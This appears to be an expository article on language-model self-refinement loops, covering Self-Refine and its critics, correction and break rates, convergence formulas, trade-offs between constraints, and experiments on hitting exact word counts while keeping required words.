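# Self-refinement by language models and the tendency to trade one metric against another

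## How a self-refinement loop works, and what it means to trade one metric against another

In self-refinement, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) revises its own draft to improve it. The model writes a first version, critiques it, and then rewrites it using the critique. This cycle can run once or many times. The model is not trained further during the process, so only the text it receives and returns changes.

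A rewrite can damage parts of the text that had nothing wrong with them. For example, a model may add a missing fact but exceed the word limit in doing so. Whether the loop helped depends on both what it repaired and what it damaged, and a single score per task cannot separate the two.

### The loop, step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of a self-refinement loop. Here, x is the task, y₀ is the first draft and f₀ is the feedback on that draft.

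1. The model receives x and writes y₀.
2. The model receives x and y₀ with an instruction to criticise, and writes f₀.
3. The model receives x, y₀ and f₀ with an instruction to revise, and writes y₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat on the newest draft, giving f₁, y₂, f₂ and so on, until a stopping rule ends the loop.

From the second revision on, the model also sees every earlier draft and critique, which is meant to keep it from repeating mistakes. Madaan and colleagues wanted the model's feedback to include a specific phrase to fix and a concrete change to make. In one of their examples, the draft is a small program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model identifies the loop as the slow part, proposes the formula n(n+1)/2, and uses it in the revision.

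The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to local debugging, in which the critique finds an omitted case and the revision repairs the affected part. Although that is the intention, nothing in step 3 confines the model to that part. The model writes a whole new text, and the good features of the old one survive only if the model reproduces them. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) calls the process "conditioned re-generation", which seems more accurate when the concern is side effects.

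Stopping rules vary. Madaan and colleagues stopped when the output reached the desired quality, or after four iterations at most. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) ran a loop that wrote proofs for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and they accepted a proof only if it passed five separate verifications. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) followed GPT-5.5 as it repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Most of the editing happened in the first few rounds, so the paper suggests stopping once the length and the amount of changed text stabilize. That saves effort, but a text can stop changing and still be wrong. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a program report every remaining fault after each revision, and the runs that failed often reproduced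 an earlier output exactly.

### Where the feedback comes from

*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the loop to a medical case in which the drafting model is the patient, a critic makes the diagnosis and a refiner gives the treatment. In self-refinement proper, one model plays all three roles. "Revision loop" is a wider term for any repeated cycle of draft, feedback and rewrite, whatever the source of the feedback.

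Feedback from the same model is cheap and always available, but it adds nothing the model did not already have. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. A different model, perhaps one trained for the purpose, can act as critic instead. A language model that grades or criticises an output, whether its own or another's, is known as a judge. When a requirement needs no judgement, a program called a checker can test it, for example by counting the words or running the code against a set of tests. A person can also read the draft and comment, though Pan and colleagues point out that human feedback costs money and takes time.

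Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed work on self-correction up to May 2024 and concluded that feedback was the bottleneck. Revision worked when reliable outside feedback was available. They found no study in which a model corrected itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers break into separately checkable parts. *RefineBench* (2025), which grades answers against checklists, also supports the importance of feedback. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 43.6% and 44.5% once they could see the checklist, which told them what to fix but not how.

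A model must also be able to act on good feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, the checker was always correct and complete, yet the 19 models' average success rates after up to eight revisions ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 99% or more. On those tasks, the strongest models have almost no difficulty acting on a correct report, while small models still have a lot.

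### Self-Refine and its early critics

Madaan and colleagues tried their loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models of the time. The tasks were to reverse the sentiment of a review, reply in a conversation, speed up a program, make a program more readable, solve school mathematics problems, invent acronyms, and write text that includes 20 to 30 given words ("constrained generation"). The average gain was about 20 percentage points, but it varied widely between tasks. GPT-4's score on conversational replies, which measures how often a judge preferred them, rose from 25.4 to 74.6, and its coverage of the given words rose from 15 to 45. Its mathematics score barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1. The reason was the feedback, which in ChatGPT's case was that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics problems.

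"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" also tests how much the quality of feedback matters. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback such as "improve this", and 0 with none. Among the failed cases examined in code and mathematics, 33% were due to feedback that put the error in the wrong place, 61% to feedback that proposed an unsuitable fix, and 6% to poor execution of good feedback.

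For some tasks, the feedback covered several aspects of quality. A critique of a conversational reply, for instance, commented separately on how engaging it was and how well it understood the user. With acronyms, Madaan and colleagues noticed that a new version could improve in one aspect and decline in another, so quality did not rise steadily from round to round. They therefore had the model score each aspect and used those scores to select the output. This is sensible provided that the model's scores match what a reader would think.

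Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-[In]Correct*, repeated five of the seven tasks and found the results unconvincing. In constrained generation, later drafts often just added text to earlier ones and frequently ignored the feedback. That task is scored by the share of required words that appear, with no measure of length, so a draft that only adds text cannot score lower than the one before it. In other tasks, the "more readable" programs simply had longer variable names, and the rewritten reviews became more and more positive.

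The same team then had the models choose between a refined draft and its predecessor. They picked the refined one between 46.5% and 58.7% of the time, depending on the task, which is close to chance. This result is hard to interpret, because *Self-[In]Correct* mainly argues that models are poor at choosing among their own outputs. The revisions may have been no better, or the models may have been unable to recognize the improvement. Human readers in the original study did prefer the refined versions, even against four unrefined attempts at once.

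The second criticism concerned reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that some earlier successes depended on using an answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without it, GPT-3.5 fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two, while GPT-4, on a sample of 200 problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then to 89.0%. On a test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in a single round, apparently because asking it to reconsider made it more likely to switch to another plausible-looking option.

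Huang and colleagues also re-examined constrained generation and found a flaw in the comparison. The original instruction for the first draft had not made clear that the text must contain *all* the given words; that requirement was clear only in the feedback. When they put it in the first instruction, ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the words in one attempt, whereas the original loop had reached 67.0% with seven calls to the model. Part of the loop's reported gain therefore came from stating the task properly. When they ran the loop on the better first drafts, coverage dropped to 75.1%.

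Language models have become better at correcting their own work since that paper. Huang and Yang's proof-writing loop solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when they instead wrote 32 solutions each and selected the best. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a system called Aletheia has since applied the cycle of generating, verifying and revising to research mathematics. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without outside feedback. The largest gains were on SAT, a logic puzzle whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%. Across all five models, revision made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25%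 of the questions on the other reasoning tests.

Results differ on tasks without an easy check. Tao and colleagues asked people and five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to guess the star rating behind a film review and then reconsider. People reduced their error by 17.8% on average, while all five models did worse on their second attempt, by 5.1% to 29.2%. Most writing is more like the film review task than the logic puzzles, and Stav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test long-form text.

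### Counting repairs and damage

A few definitions make it possible to state the problem exactly. A *criterion* is one thing on which someone measures an output, such as length, coverage, accuracy or tone. A *constraint* is a criterion with a yes-or-no answer, such as "at most 120 words". If a task x has constraints c₁ to cₙ, and each c(y) equals 1 when draft y meets the constraint and 0 when it does not, then *joint success* is the product

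J(x, y) = c₁(y) × c₂(y) × … × cₙ(y).

When the scores for each constraint are multiplied together, a single zero makes the product zero. A draft that meets nine of ten constraints therefore fails, even if another draft met the tenth.

Two rates describe what a revision does on the way there:

- correction rate = unmet criteria that the revision fixes ÷ all criteria unmet before it
- break rate = met criteria that the revision damages ÷ all criteria met before it

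*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same pair of measures, which it calls RecoveryRate and HarmRate, in the simplest case, where the only criterion is whether each of many answers is right. The results show why both measures are needed. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B began with 230 correct answers out of 1,319. Its revisions corrected 381 wrong answers and broke 44 right ones, for a net gain of 25.5 points, even though it lost 19.1% of its originally correct answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the larger Llama 3.1 70B broke only 5.4% of its correct answers but still ended up 1.1 points worse off. Both models corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The net change also depends on the starting point, and the larger model had far more correct answers to lose because about 89% of its first answers were right.

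The answer key in the older experiments stopped the loop from changing any correct answer, which held the break rate at zero.

### An invented example: the kettle

In an invented example, a shop wants a product description for a kettle. The text must meet six constraints: it can be at most 120 words long, and it must state the kettle's capacity, power, weight, automatic switch-off and two-year guarantee.

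| Version | Instruction to the model | Words | Facts stated | Constraints met (of 6) | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 0 | Write the text | 96 | 3 | 4 | No |
| Revision 1 | Add the two missing facts | 141 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Revision 2 | Cut to 120 words | 118 | 4 | 5 | No |

Each revision made the changes requested in the feedback but broke a constraint that the previous draft had met. Revision 1 added both facts (a correction rate of 100%) but exceeded the word limit, one of the four constraints draft 0 had met (a break rate of 25%). Revision 2 restored the word limit (again a correction rate of 100%) but dropped the guarantee, one of the five constraints revision 1 had met (a break rate of 20%). An evaluation that checked only the requested changes would give both revisions full marks.

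The count of met constraints also reveals little. It rises from four to five and stays there, which looks like progress followed by a plateau, but revision 2 replaced one fault with another. If the shop treats "states all five facts" as one constraint, every version meets exactly one of two constraints. The two revisions tie for the highest score on the first count, so it can't decide between them, and none of the three versions can go on the website.

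### Forced trade-offs and avoidable breakage

The revision of the kettle text did not have to drop the guarantee. All five facts fit in one 20-word sentence: "This 1.7-litre kettle draws 2,200 watts, weighs 1.1 kilograms, switches itself off at the boil and carries a two-year guarantee." That leaves a hundred words for charm. Since a text can meet every constraint, the loss of the guarantee was *avoidable breakage*, meaning damage that a better revision would not have done.

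Now suppose the shop's lawyers add a rule that the text must also reproduce a 130-word safety warning exactly. No text can contain the whole warning and stay within 120 words, so every version must fail at least one of the two requirements. This is a *forced trade-off*, a conflict in the task itself. More rounds of revision can only change which requirement fails, so somebody has to change the brief or decide which requirement to drop.

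From the outside the two cases can look identical. In both, the word count improves while the content suffers, then the reverse. What separates them is whether a fully successful text exists, and an experimenter can settle that in advance by supplying one. Jiang and colleagues did so in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* for two of their three groups of tasks, those that prescribe certain words and their positions and those that combine sentence counts with forbidden words or sentence lengths. Every case comes with a human-written answer that meets all of its constraints, so no failure there is the fault of the task. (A failure need not be breakage, of course. The model may never have met the constraint in the first place.)

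A single text that meets both criteria proves that the conflict was not forced, but failing to find one after a long search proves very little, unless arithmetic rules it out, as it does with the safety warning. The test is harder to apply when criteria come in degrees. A reply can be warmer or cooler, a report more or less thorough, and past some point a report can't become more thorough without becoming longer. But a draft may be well short of that point, and if a model then cuts useful material while leaving padding in place, it has made a trade that the task did not require.

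## What simple mathematical models of revision predict

The correction rate and the break rate describe a single past revision. If both stay the same from round to round, they also predict where repeated revision will end up. The algebra is short, and three research groups published versions of it in 2025 and 2026.

### From one round to many

Let p be the share of answers that are right before a revision, c the correction rate and g the break rate. The right answers afterwards are the old ones that survived, p(1 − g), plus the wrong ones that the revision fixed, (1 − p)c. The new share is therefore

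p′ = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)c.

The formula also holds if p is the share of constraints that a set of drafts meets. Subtracting p from it gives the change, (1 − p)c − pg, so a revision helps only when (1 − p)c exceeds pg.

Suppose a model fixes 40% of its wrong answers and breaks 10% of its right ones. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right at the start, a revision fixes 160 and breaks 60, which leaves 700 right. If 900 are right at the start, a revision at the same rates fixes 40 and breaks 90, which leaves 850 right. Accuracy falls in the second case because the model starts with fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to break.

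With further rounds, the weaker start goes from 700 to 750 and 775, and the stronger one falls from 850 to 825 and then to about 812. Both approach 800, and the distance halves each time. In general, the share tends to

c/(c + g),

which is the value of p at which the change is zero. The distance from it shrinks by a factor of 1 − c − g per round (here 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5). The limit is also the threshold: a revision raises the share when p is below c/(c + g) and lowers it when p is above. The first draft has no influence on the limit, so a long enough loop wastes a good one.

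A steady score does not mean that the answers have stopped changing. At 800 right answers, each further round fixes 80 and breaks 80.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the condition for revision to improve accuracy as c > g × p/(1 − p), where c is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, g is the share of right answers it makes wrong, and p is the share of answers that were right before revision. Reitich notes that the multiplier, p/(1 − p), rises steeply. It is 3 when 75% of the answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a model that makes more than one in 19 of its right answers wrong becomes less accurate even if it fixes every wrong one.

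When a model starts with most answers right, revision can lower its score even if it breaks only a small share of them. In a case from Zhang, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus started with 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K answers right. Its revisions fixed 27 of the 99 wrong answers but broke 31 of the right ones, about one in 40, so it finished with four fewer right answers. It would have had to fix about 31% of its errors to break even, and it fixed 27%.

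### Do measured rates predict anything?

The formula always matches the results on the answers used to measure its rates, because there it only restates the counts. Testing it means checking whether those rates also predict the results on other answers.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the rates measured in a single round to predict how accuracy would change over several rounds. They compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds, using eight models and eight datasets. In each round, the model answered the question again with its previous answer in view. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy followed the curve closely and approached the limit without passing it. They also varied the starting accuracy from 0% to 100% by choosing which answers the model received as its own. All the runs ended at about the same level, as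 the formula predicts. When they held the break rate at zero by stopping at the first right answer, accuracy climbed towards 100%, which is the limit the formula gives in that case, since c/(c + 0) = 1.

Reitich tested prediction on new problems, with smaller open models from the Llama 3.2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In the main experiment, a model solved an arithmetic problem, read a worked solution (from another model or from itself) and then solved the problem again. The problems had five levels of depth, based on how many operations were nested inside one another. Reitich used rates from two batches to predict the accuracy at each depth in a third. The average error was 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points when Llama 3.2 read its own solution and 2.7 to 5.1 points when a model read another model's solution. The largest single error was about 14 points.

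The predictions got worse when the mix of problems changed. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, predictions from one overall pair of rates were off by 0.8 points on the original mix, but by an average of 7.1 points on tests containing only one depth. Using separate rates for each depth cut that average to about 3.8. Predictions for two different steps in sequence combined separately measured rates, which assumes that the second step treats all right answers alike, whatever happened to them before. These predictions missed the final accuracy by 12.1 points on one of six groups of problems and by 10.7 on another. Using rates specific to each group reduced those errors to 1.7 and 6.2.

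Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use a Markov model in which each answer switches between correct and incorrect with fixed probabilities. They derive the same threshold and recommend another round only when c/g exceeds p/(1 − p). Across seven models and three sets of reasoning questions, they found that revision harmed every model except those with a break rate below 0.5%. The exceptions were o3-mini (up 3.4 points), Claude Opus 4.6 (up 0.6) and o4-mini (unchanged). GPT-5 was among the models that declined.

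That 0.5% boundary does not follow from the formula. At 90% accuracy, a model that breaks 0.5% of its right answers needs to fix only 4.5% of its wrong ones to break even, while a model that fixes 40% can break up to 4.4% before it loses accuracy. A boundary as low as 0.5% suggests that the models in the sample fixed few of their errors. The ratio of the fix rate to the break rate is a safer guide than the break rate alone, because a model can break many right answers and still gain overall. In Reitich's main experiment, Mistral broke 5.8% of its right answers after reading Llama 3.2's solutions, yet its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

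In Liu and Meng's most persuasive result, telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it cut its break rate from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The same prompt made almost no difference to models that already had low break rates. They conclude that a prompt can suppress damage, but that raising the correction rate probably requires training.

### Why the rates do not stay put

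A revision can fix a wrong answer only if the model decides to change it and the change then succeeds. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split both rates along these lines, for loops that revise an answer only when the model's confidence in it is low:

- c = share of wrong answers selected for revision × share of those that the revision repairs
- g = share of right answers selected for revision × share of those that the revision damages

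A model that selects half of its wrong answers and repairs 80% of those has the 40% correction rate used above. If it also selects one in eight right answers and damages 80% of those, its break rate is 10%. Better error detection would improve both figures even if the model got no better at rewriting.

The feedback procedure therefore matters a great deal. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) is a useful contrast to the plain loop.

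The paper compares its guided checking with Self-Refine and other methods. Guided checking corrected 152 wrong answers and made only 5 right ones wrong. Its average accuracy across four models was 63.8%, 13.5 points higher than Self-Refine's.

Adding material to the request can also make revision more harmful. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that had passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when the request also included material that Mistral had produced for the same task. Reitich concludes that the rates are "not fixed properties of a model", and that anyone who changes the input has to measure them again.

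The correction rate can fall even when neither the model nor the prompt changes, because the model tends to fix the easier errors first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, of which it can never fix 50 and has an 80% chance of fixing each of the others. On average, it fixes 40 in the first round, a rate of 40%. That leaves 60 wrong answers, only 10 of them fixable, so it fixes about 8 in the next round, a rate of 13%. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama 3 8B, so the decline is not always large, but a forecast based on the first round will tend to overestimate later rates when some errors are much harder to fix than others. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of models repairing their own programs, found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

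Calculating either rate requires knowing which answers were right before and after the revision, not just how many. In the older experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers out of 200. Reitich calculates that this fits anything from no repairs and 8 breakages to 9 repairs and 17 breakages. The scoring program may also miss an answer in the model's text and count it as wrong. If the revision states the same answer more legibly, the change looks like a repair. Chen and colleagues found apparent gains of up to 27.5 points in tests of two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Among the questions where the program could find both answers, the net gain was zero.

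### Several constraints at once

A draft is less likely to meet all its constraints than to meet any particular one. For example, if it has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of ten constraints, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 90% would require about a 99% chance on each constraint. Revision can also undo success. If a draft meets all ten constraints and a revision has an independent 5% chance of breaking each one, the revision has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one.

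Some evidence supports the assumption of independence. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve constraints and used programs to check every one. Failing one constraint was only weakly correlated with failing another (the average correlation was +0.07). Most of this correlation came from shared features of the text, as when a wrong sentence count violates several constraints together.

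Two of her results complicate the illustration. Each added constraint lowered the average success rate per constraint to about 92% of its previous level, so a fixed 95% is too high. With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, but multiplying eight rates of 41% together gives less than 0.1%. Much of that gap probably comes from pooling very different models, since the strongest ones account for most of the cases where every constraint was met. GPT-5.5, the best of them, met all the constraints in 64.2% of its tasks, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 7.2%.

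Self-correction helped only a little: it let the models handle one or two more constraints before joint success collapsed.

### When one repair causes the next fault

Vasileva's near-independence applies to which constraints a draft fails, not to what happens when a model revises it. Editing a draft to meet one constraint can easily affect whether it meets another, even if the two fail independently in first drafts.

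Suppose a text has a word limit and a list of required facts, and each revision repairs the one fault identified in the feedback. Let h be the probability that the repair breaks the other constraint. If h is 1, adding the missing fact always pushes the text over the word limit, and cutting it back always removes a required fact. Every draft therefore meets exactly one of the two constraints. The average pass rate stays at 50%, which is the limit that the two-rate formula gives when c and g are both 100%. No draft meets both constraints, whereas 25% of drafts (50% × 50%) would if the two were independent.

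More rounds can work when h, the chance that repairing one constraint breaks the other, is lower. At h = 0.6, 40% of repairs leave both constraints met, and a loop that stops once both are met succeeds within three rounds 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). At h = 0.9, it succeeds 27% of the time. In a forced trade-off, where no text can meet both constraints, h is 1 whoever does the editing. Otherwise, a more careful edit can lower h, for example by cutting padding instead of a fact.

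### Overshoot, oscillation and rollback

Models from control theory, the engineering of feedback systems such as thermostats, also include the size of each correction. Suppose a text should have exactly 120 words and the draft has 140, an error of +20. If each revision removes k times the current error, the next error is (1 − k) times the current one.

| Strength of correction, k | Error in words, draft by draft | Result |
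|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20, +10, +5 | Steady approach |
| 1.5 | +20, −10, +5 | Overshoot that dies away |
| 2 | +20, −20, +20 | Endless oscillation |
| 2.5 | +20, −30, +45 | Growing error |

A correction overshoots when it passes the target and leaves an error on the other side. A model that responds too strongly to "too long" can therefore keep missing the target even when the feedback is always correct.

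In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) built a correction loop on these ideas, though they use "overshoot" more broadly for any correction that makes the output worse. A detector gives each answer an error score based on disagreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence and a check of each logical step. If the score rises by more than 0.1 after a revision, the system rolls back to the previous version. If the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but not the one from the previous round, the system treats this as oscillation and picks the saved version with the lowest error score.

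Wu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks, most of which contained one planted error. It reached 79.8% accuracy, against 70.3% for Self-Refine and 58.4% with no correction. Its overshoot rate was 8.2%, against 18.3% for Self-Refine, and its oscillation rate was 3.6%, against 11.2%. Removing rollback raised overshoot to 15.6% and lowered accuracy to 77.1%. The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence, because Wu and colleagues measure overshoot with the same error score that triggers the rollback.

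A single score also protects a text with several criteria only weakly. In the kettle example, draft 0 met four constraints and revision 1 met five, so rollback based on the total would have kept revision 1, even though it had just broken the word limit.

### Textual relaxation

Repeated polishing often behaves more calmly. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* describes it as "textual relaxation": each revision moves the text towards a form that the model prefers, and the edits shrink as it gets closer. The measure is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one version into the next, divided by the length of the longer version. For GPT-5.5 at its default settings, the average edit followed the curve

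edit size ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

where t is 0 for the first revision. That amounts to changes of about 6.6%, 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the first four rounds, levelling off at 0.7%. With the randomness in the model's word choice turned down to its minimum, all 50 abstracts reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

The instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid unnecessary paraphrasing probably contributed to this, since they encouraged GPT-5.5 to make small edits. A loop that requires a new improvement every round might not settle so quickly.

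The curve does not measure whether a text meets a criterion. A 141-word kettle description that the model returns unchanged is still 21 words too long. The study therefore checked quality separately by having Gemini 3.5 Flash compare versions of ten abstracts. It chose the final version every time and found no loss of technical accuracy. This is encouraging for polishing, but the sample was small, there was only one automated judge, and the abstracts had no competing constraints such as a strict word limit.

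Not every loop settles on a single text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The versions tended to alternate between two forms, so each was closer to the version two rounds back than to the one just before it. Polishing and clarifying paragraphs produced similar cycles, and the paraphrasing cycle persisted when the prompt varied at random or the model changed between rounds. Both forms can keep the same meaning, so such a cycle need not involve any trade between criteria. Finding out whether it does requires checking each version against the criteria.

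## Hitting an exact length while keeping required content

The kettle description had to stay within a word limit and include the required facts. A program can count words and check for particular terms without any judgement, so researchers can see exactly what each revision fixed and what it broke.

In *ConInstruct* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues found that seven language models met length constraints less often than any other kind. They gave the models 100 instructions to write emails, stories, articles and similar texts, each combining constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o graded the results. It is a slightly awkward choice because language models count badly, but its verdicts closely matched human ones on a sample of 150 constraints.

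In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), Xiao, Wang and colleagues had three small models (Llama 3.1 8B and two from the Qwen3 family) write summaries and then estimate the length of each one. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. A revision loop can do the counting, so that the model only has to edit.

### An exact count and a few required words

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, published in September 2026, contains the strictest test of this kind. Jiang and colleagues set 480 writing tasks, each with an exact word count between 10 and 500 and three to five required words or phrases, about 95% of which were single words. The prompts came from four public collections that pair prompts with human responses, and each target word count was the length of the human response.

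After every draft, a checker reported the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and which required words were missing. The model revised up to eight times, each time seeing this report and all its earlier drafts. The loop stopped at the first draft that met every constraint, so no later revision could undo a success. The table shows, for nine of the 19 models, the percentage of tasks each had completed successfully by each stage.

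| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 revisions | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 13.4 | 69.3 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 | 6.3 | 41.1 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
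| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Even the best models rarely succeeded on the first draft, but an exact count is a strict standard. If a model's drafts for a 200-word target are equally likely to have any length from 180 to 220 words, it will hit 200 once in 41 attempts on average. Success also depends on the prompt. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a prompting method that reached about 99% compliance with exact lengths in a single pass. That result is for length alone, without required words.

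The chance of success rose with each revision. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 29% of its remaining tasks in the first revision, 45% in the second, 58% in the third and 75% in the fourth. In the two-rate model, by contrast, a correction rate tends to fall as the easy errors run out. The chance of success probably rose here because a revision that misses the target can still leave a smaller error for the next one to fix. For all seven models that Jiang and colleagues accessed through online services, the average chance of success in revisions five and six was at least as high as in the first two.

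Model size did not predict performance well. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, and also beat the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus.

GPT-5.6 Sol eventually succeeded on all but two of the 480 tasks. Its successes show that the constraints in those tasks could all be met at once, so incompatible constraints can explain almost none of the other models' failures.

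### The same first draft, revised by different models

A model might fail because it starts from a worse draft. To test this, Jiang and colleagues gave different models the same first drafts for 240 of the tasks.

| Who wrote the first draft | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised it | Success when another model revised it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 33.8%; Qwen3 14B: 17.1%; GLM-4 9B: 12.9% |
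| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 25.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B: 15.8% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B: 8.3% |

Llama led by at least 42 points whichever model wrote the draft, so its advantage came from how it revised. It did slightly better with other models' drafts than with its own, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

### Asking for ten more words

Jiang and colleagues then tested single edits by asking ten models to lengthen or shorten each of 72 fixed texts by 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words. For each model, they plotted the requested change against the median actual change. A model that always changed the length by the requested amount would produce a straight diagonal line.

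Several models departed from that line. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text, yet add too little when asked to lengthen one. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every request from ten words fewer to 20 words more. In the control-theory model, Qwen3 32B's excessive cuts correspond to a correction strength k above 1, its insufficient additions to a k below 1, and 30B-A3B's lack of change to a k of zero. A single k therefore describes some models badly, because the same model can overshoot in one direction and undershoot in the other.

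It is tempting to think that a cautious reviser would do better in a loop, since it damages less. The comparison between two models of the same size points the other way:

| Result on 48 of the texts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit went in the right direction | 90.1% | 47.4% |
| Edit left a larger error than before | 21.1% | 14.2% |
| Edit left the word count unchanged | 5.8% | 49.8% |
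| Success after eight revisions (main experiment) | 79.4% | 9.6% |

Llama made the error worse more often than Qwen did, but it almost always changed the length, usually in the right direction. In a loop that stops at the first success, a bad edit is acceptable if a later one can repair it, but an edit that doesn't change the length makes no progress.

The instruction training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to have made the two models behave less alike. Before that training, both often left the length unchanged, and both made the error worse in about half of their edits. Afterwards, Llama rarely left the length unchanged. Qwen made the error worse much less often, but its share of edits that left the length unchanged rose from 35.9% to 49.8%. The two companies' training differed in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which part was responsible.

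Edits that are accurate on average are not enough either. Gemma 2 9B's median edits followed the diagonal fairly closely in both directions, but the model succeeded in only 29.6% of the tasks. The median doesn't show how widely individual edits vary, and any deviation misses an exact target.

The curves also only loosely predict length changes in real revision loops. Using each model's own curve instead of a shared one cut the average prediction error from 17.5 words to 15.5. But for six of the nine models tested, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve.

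### How the failed runs end

Jiang and colleagues sort failed length runs into seven categories. They test a run against each definition in this order and assign it to the earliest match:

- **Missing word:** the final draft has exactly the right length but lacks a required word.
- **Repeated draft:** two drafts in the run are identical, character for character.
- **Repeated crossing:** the text switches between too long and too short at least twice.
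- **Repeated error:** two drafts in a row miss the target by the same number of words, although the wording differs.
- **Near miss:** some draft came within two words of the target.
- **Partial progress:** the final draft is closer to the target than the first one was.
- **No progress:** none of the above.

The order matters because a run can fit several definitions. A run that keeps crossing the target and also returns to an earlier draft counts as a repeated draft.

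Of the 5,272 failed length runs, 84.8% repeated an earlier draft exactly. More than half (55.4%) ended with three identical drafts in a row, and another 13.6% ended in a cycle of two to four drafts. The last five categories contain only runs that never repeated a draft, so together they cover at most the remaining 802 failures (15.2%). Endless oscillation with a new text each time, which the simple control model predicts for a strong overcorrection, is therefore uncommon among these failures.

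Once a draft has the right length, models seem to rarely lose it while fixing another fault. A draft can have the exact count and still lack a required word, so the next revision must insert the word without changing the total. Among the models reached through online services, Jiang and colleagues found only five runs that hit the exact count and later lost it. But most failed runs by these models never got the length right, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can keep a length it has already achieved.

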